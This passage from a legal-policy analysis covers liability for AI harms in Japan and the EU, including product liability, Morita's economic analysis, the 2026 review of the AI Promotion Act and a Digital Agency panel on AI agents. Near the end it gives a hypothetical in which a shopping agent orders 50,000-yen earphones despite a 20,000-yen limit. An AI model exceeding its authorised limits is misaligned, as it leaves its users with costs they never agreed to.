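The European Union has taken the opposite approach. 大塚 (2024), in *小塚報告「AI製品に対応した EUの製造物責任ディレクティヴ改正」に対する若干のコメント*, explained that the revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. It also extends the time for judging a defect beyond the sale, for as long as the product remains under the maker's control. Courts must presume a defect in some situations, such as when a maker disobeys an order to disclose evidence. 大塚 questioned whether the opacity of AI is enough to justify this burden on makers.

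The directive came into force in December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

Under the new rules, a worker burned in the battery fire could rely on strict liability in all three cases, because the directive covers software whether it is built into a device, downloaded or run in the cloud. The worker could also sue the supplier of a faulty AI component directly, which reduces the recourse problem. But the warehouse would get nothing for its cargo, because the directive, unlike the Japanese Act, compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for business.

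### Whether the narrow definition makes sense

Hirano defends the Japanese definition on historical grounds. Product liability developed to deal with the faulty items that mass production inevitably turns out, and he argues that extending it to intangible software would contradict that purpose. He thinks scholars may propose the extension, but that it is not an acceptable reading of the existing law. He is right about the text of the Act, but the history is a less convincing reason to keep the definition, because Hirano himself shows that design defects have since become the centre of the subject, and software can be badly designed.

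In *An Economic Analysis of the Legal Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, Morita (2017) argues that AI will never be perfect, so preventing accidents takes effort from everyone involved. Morita argues that both negligence and strict liability can encourage this effort, provided that strict liability reduces victims' awards when they were careless themselves. Morita finds that Japanese law broadly fits this model and that the AI industry has little to fear from it. But if both rules work, the argument does not show that software should stay outside the Act.

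A better argument for the narrow definition is that AI usually causes physical injury through a machine, so most injured people can already sue a manufacturer. The definition also protects developers of ordinary software, including small developers, from strict liability for uses they do not control.

The strongest objection is that a victim's rights depend on how the model was supplied, even when the same bad advice starts the same fire. This will matter more as people take advice on medicines or electrical repairs from apps and chatbots, where there may be no defective machine and no manufacturer to sue.

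Yamada and colleagues note that only the Act's time limits have changed in about 30 years. They report that discussion of product liability in Japan is more active than ever, and that the Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying what the European directive could mean for the Act.

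## Whether Japan needs new liability legislation

On 2 April 2025, Fukuoka published *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter on the bill that became the AI Promotion Act, which the Cabinet had approved about five weeks earlier. His firm's English page, *Read AI new law* (2025), lists him as the only author. The newsletter covers regulation and penalties and does not discuss tort, product liability or compensation, but some of his reasoning about when a new AI law is useful also applies to compensation.

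### The case for a law without penalties

Much of the newsletter explains the government's view that existing statutes and guidelines should deal with the risks of AI where they can, and that a general AI law should cover only the rest. The European Union instead chose detailed rules and heavy sanctions. Fukuoka compares the Japanese bill to the country's "basic laws" on subjects such as education and disaster response, which set out national policy and leave the details to other statutes.

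Fukuoka rejects the criticism that the bill is ineffective without penalties. He accepts that penalties could discourage innovation, but gives more weight to the variety of ways in which people use AI. He argues that a sector law can balance the interests in its field more finely, so the statute on medicines and medical devices is a better place for rules on medical AI, and the Road Transport Vehicle Act for rules on cars. He concedes that some sector laws lag behind AI and says the government should update them.

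Fukuoka also thinks that even without penalties, the state has some influence over businesses. Article 16 allows it to investigate harmful uses of AI and give businesses guidance, and he suggests it could publish the names of the worst offenders.

This is close to the approach in the *Interim Report* of the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group, which also starts from existing law and soft law. Fukuoka was a member of the study group, and the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists Hirano as another member. The report is collective, so it is not evidence of either man's view. It cites a survey in which only 13% of respondents in Japan thought they could use AI safely under current rules, while 77% thought AI needed regulation.

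### How far this applies to compensation

Fukuoka's defence of the AI Promotion Act does not show that Japan can do without liability reform. Parliament could be right to leave penalties out of the Act even if the compensation rules are inadequate, because fines go to the state and do not compensate victims.

His preference for sector laws does apply to civil liability. In his 2017 paper, Hatsuru Morita of Tohoku University points out that the Civil Code and the Product Liability Act are hard to revise for each new technology because they are general laws. Japan already has separate liability statutes for car accidents and nuclear damage, and parliament can adjust these more easily. Someone who agrees with Fukuoka about penalties could therefore support a liability statute for delivery robots but oppose one for all AI.

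The assumption that other laws will fill the gap is less convincing for compensation. For example, a warehouse worker burned after following an independent chatbot's advice still has to prove negligence. Fukuoka's concession about outdated laws also matters more for compensation, because a ministry can issue guidance while it waits for parliament, but a later amendment will not normally help someone already injured.

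Regulation cannot simply replace compensation either. Morita explains that lawmakers often lack the information to set the right safety rules, and that officials have less reason to enforce them than a victim has to sue. But compensation gives businesses too little reason to be careful if victims cannot prove their claims, the harm is hard to value, or the business could never afford to pay.

### Accidents that several parties could prevent

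Morita's main argument is that a liability rule should give everyone who could prevent an accident a reason to do so.

Suppose an AI-controlled machine could injure a passer-by, causing a loss of 10 million yen. The developer can spend 200,000 yen on testing, and the user can spend 100,000 yen on monitoring. In this invented example, the chance of an accident is 10% with no precautions, 5% with testing alone, 6% with monitoring alone and 2% with both.

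| Precautions | Cost of precautions (yen) | Expected accident loss (yen) | Total (yen) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Testing only | 200,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Monitoring only | 100,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| Both | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

The best result is for both the developer and the user to take precautions. But if the developer has to pay for every accident, whatever the user does, the user saves 100,000 yen by not monitoring. The developer still tests, and the total cost is 700,000 yen.

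A negligence rule solves this problem. A user who skips the monitoring faces an expected liability of 500,000 yen, so spending 100,000 yen on monitoring is worthwhile. The developer has a similar reason to test. Strict liability for the developer also works if the user has to pay after failing to monitor. This is roughly what Morita means by strict liability with a contributory negligence defence. In the pure form of that defence, a careless party loses the whole claim, whereas Japanese courts usually reduce the award.

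Negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions, but some accidents still happen when everybody is careful. The passer-by bears the loss from those accidents under negligence, while the developer pays for it under strict liability. An argument about prevention alone does not show which rule is fairer.

According to Morita, judges can probably tell whether a user followed the instructions more easily than whether a developer made its AI safe enough. This favours a rule that looks at the user's conduct first and makes the developer or device maker pay if the user was careful. Morita also suggests that the remaining loss should fall on somebody who can insure against it. With self-driving cars, that is more likely to be a large car maker than an AI start-up or a private owner.

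Morita approves of the basic structure of Japan's existing law and warns that exempting AI companies from liability to help the industry could weaken their incentives. However, the analysis assumes that the parties can prove what caused the accident. Morita acknowledges that this may be extremely difficult with opaque AI and that the law may then need to change the burden of proof. The paper is therefore a good argument against making one party pay for everything, but a much weaker argument against reform in general.

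### Guidance or a wider Product Liability Act

The least disruptive option is to keep the statutes and explain how they apply, as METI has done. A ministry can revise guidance quickly as AI improves, without parliament having to predict how the technology will develop. Negligence law is already flexible enough to cover both a landlord's scoring tool and a factory robot. This option also fits the role Fukuoka gives to soft law.

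But METI's guidance does not bind the courts, and it cannot make a downloaded file count as a physical product. Morita notes that insurers may hesitate to sell liability cover if they cannot predict court decisions. Guidance reduces that uncertainty only if judges follow it, and there are few AI cases to show whether they will.

Extending the Product Liability Act to software would help the burned worker more, because the worker could then bring a claim against the chatbot company over a defect, as the EU's revised directive allows. The company can also spread the cost across its customers, which the worker cannot do.

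Parliament would have to decide how to treat open-source developers and later updates. The worker would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, which is difficult when every model makes some mistakes. Because the Act covers harm to life, body or property, the change would probably do little for someone whose only loss is financial, such as a tenant rejected by a biased model.

### Operator liability with compulsory insurance

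Japan's 1955 statute on car accidents offers a different model. Under Article 3, a person who operates a car for their own benefit must pay for deaths and injuries unless they can prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Few defendants can prove all three, so this is close to strict liability. Compulsory insurance covers the victim's losses up to a limit.

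Under a similar law for delivery robots, an injured pedestrian could claim compensation from the robot's operator without finding out whether the sensors, the model or the maintenance was to blame. The insurer could investigate the cause later and seek to recover the payout from the maker. The pedestrian would also have some protection if the operator went bankrupt.

Compulsory insurance also deals with what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A start-up with assets of 10 million yen has too little reason to prevent an accident that would cost 100 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Insurance can also make people careless, because the insurer pays for the loss. Morita notes that insurers respond by making customers pay the first part of a loss or by charging more after claims.

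This model would be hard to extend to all AI. A car has an identifiable operator and causes familiar kinds of accident. With the chatbot, the operator might be the software company, the warehouse or even the worker who typed the question. Insurers would also struggle to set one premium for a system that writes emails in one office and gives electrical advice in another. The model is much better suited to robots and drones in public places, where the victims are strangers and the operator is easy to identify. A statute limited to those machines would also fit Fukuoka's preference for sector laws.

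### Making it easier to prove a claim

The European Commission tried to address the problem of proof in its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022. The proposal kept negligence as the basis of liability but would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI. If a defendant refused, the court could have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

The proposal also would have let courts presume part of the causal chain. If a victim showed that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output caused the damage, the court could presume that the fault led to the output, as long as that was reasonably likely. The defendant could then try to disprove it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Since the directive never became law, there is no evidence of how well it would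 have worked.

A presumption like the European one might help the victim in METI's inspection example, who could show only a two-in-three chance that a more accurate model would have prevented the injury. The business would then have to show that the better model would also have missed the object.

The main objection to the presumption is that a careful company might lose a case because nobody can explain its model. A small developer might also settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it. Limiting the presumption to cases where the victim has already proved carelessness, or where the defendant has withheld evidence, would address much of this concern.

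Making proof easier is the reform that most directly addresses the problem Morita set aside. Japanese judges can already presume negligence or a defect in some cases, but victims cannot know in advance whether a judge will do so. A statute would make these presumptions more predictable. It would not help somebody injured by an AI error that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. That person would need strict liability or insurance.

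### The government's review of the AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The Act requires the government to review it when necessary but sets no date. In his newsletter, Fukuoka contrasted this with the three-year reviews of the personal information law.

In the AI Basic Plan of 14 July 2026, the government promised to review the AI legal system, including the Act, actively and continually (One Asia Lawyers Group, *日本の AI 法制*, 2026). A Cabinet Office working group began meeting in October. Fukuoka sits on the AI strategy panel that the working group is part of, but he is not one of the group's seven members.

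On 11 November 2026, officials showed the working group a draft plan for binding rules, which the news site 日本時事新聞 described in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Providers of AI above a certain capability would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the state. The government could recommend further measures and issue orders, with penalties for disobeying the orders. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover less capable AI and other risks.

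On 27 November, the strategy panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament.

This weakens Fukuoka's argument that penalties belong in sector laws. His examples were medicine and cars, which already have detailed legislation, but officials now say that existing laws do not adequately cover businesses providing AI as a service. One working group member pointed out that sector laws mostly regulate uses of AI and therefore miss the development and testing of models. The plan still uses new law only where existing law falls short, but the government has found a larger gap than Fukuoka described.

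Penalties also make the definition of AI more important. Fukuoka thought there was little practical reason to debate the definition while the Act had no penalties. Now the government has to decide which models the new duties cover. 日本時事新聞 reported that officials compared the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations with California's 10^26, and that one member wanted to measure capabilities as well because the computing power needed is likely to fall.

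The duties and powers in the November draft concern safety, not compensation, but they could still help some victims indirectly. If a provider ignored a legal duty, a court might treat that as evidence of negligence, and the provider's reports to the state might show what it knew. Such evidence would be more useful after a cyberattack than after bad advice about a battery.

### A separate panel on responsibility for AI agents

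Another panel held its first meeting at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026. It will examine legal liability and relief for damage as AI agents spread, according to *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (Jiji Press, 2026). Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, who also leads the working group on the AI Promotion Act, chairs the 12-member panel. It is unconfirmed whether Fukuoka is a member.

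The panel's parent council had already heard calls in October to clarify who is bound by an AI agent's contracts, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). The site's report on the new panel, *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), describes an example from the Digital Agency in which a customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorises it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts. One company developed the ordering function, and another provides the agent to the customer.

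If a human assistant had placed the order, Article 110 of the Civil Code could bind the customer to it even if the assistant had exceeded their authority, as long as the shop had good reason to believe the assistant had that authority. An AI system cannot hold legal rights or duties, so it is unclear whether the same rule can apply. If the sale is valid, the customer owes 30,000 yen more than the limit and may try to recover the excess from the provider or the developer. If it is invalid, the shop may be left with the cost of the cancelled order.

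The Digital Agency suggests that the developer should design the function properly, the provider should explain the service and design it well, and the customer should manage the agent's permissions and check transactions. This resembles Morita's approach of giving everyone a reason to prevent accidents. But the agency has not said who should pay for a loss, and these duties leave that question open when all three parties have fulfilled them.

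Besides contracts, the panel's agenda includes the possible use of the Product Liability Act, insurance, accident investigations and the logs needed to find out what an agent did, according to 日本時事新聞. The Digital Agency wants to prevent a "vacuum of responsibility" in which nobody is liable, and it recognises that victims may struggle to prove causation. The panel will continue this work in 2027 and aims to report as early as June.
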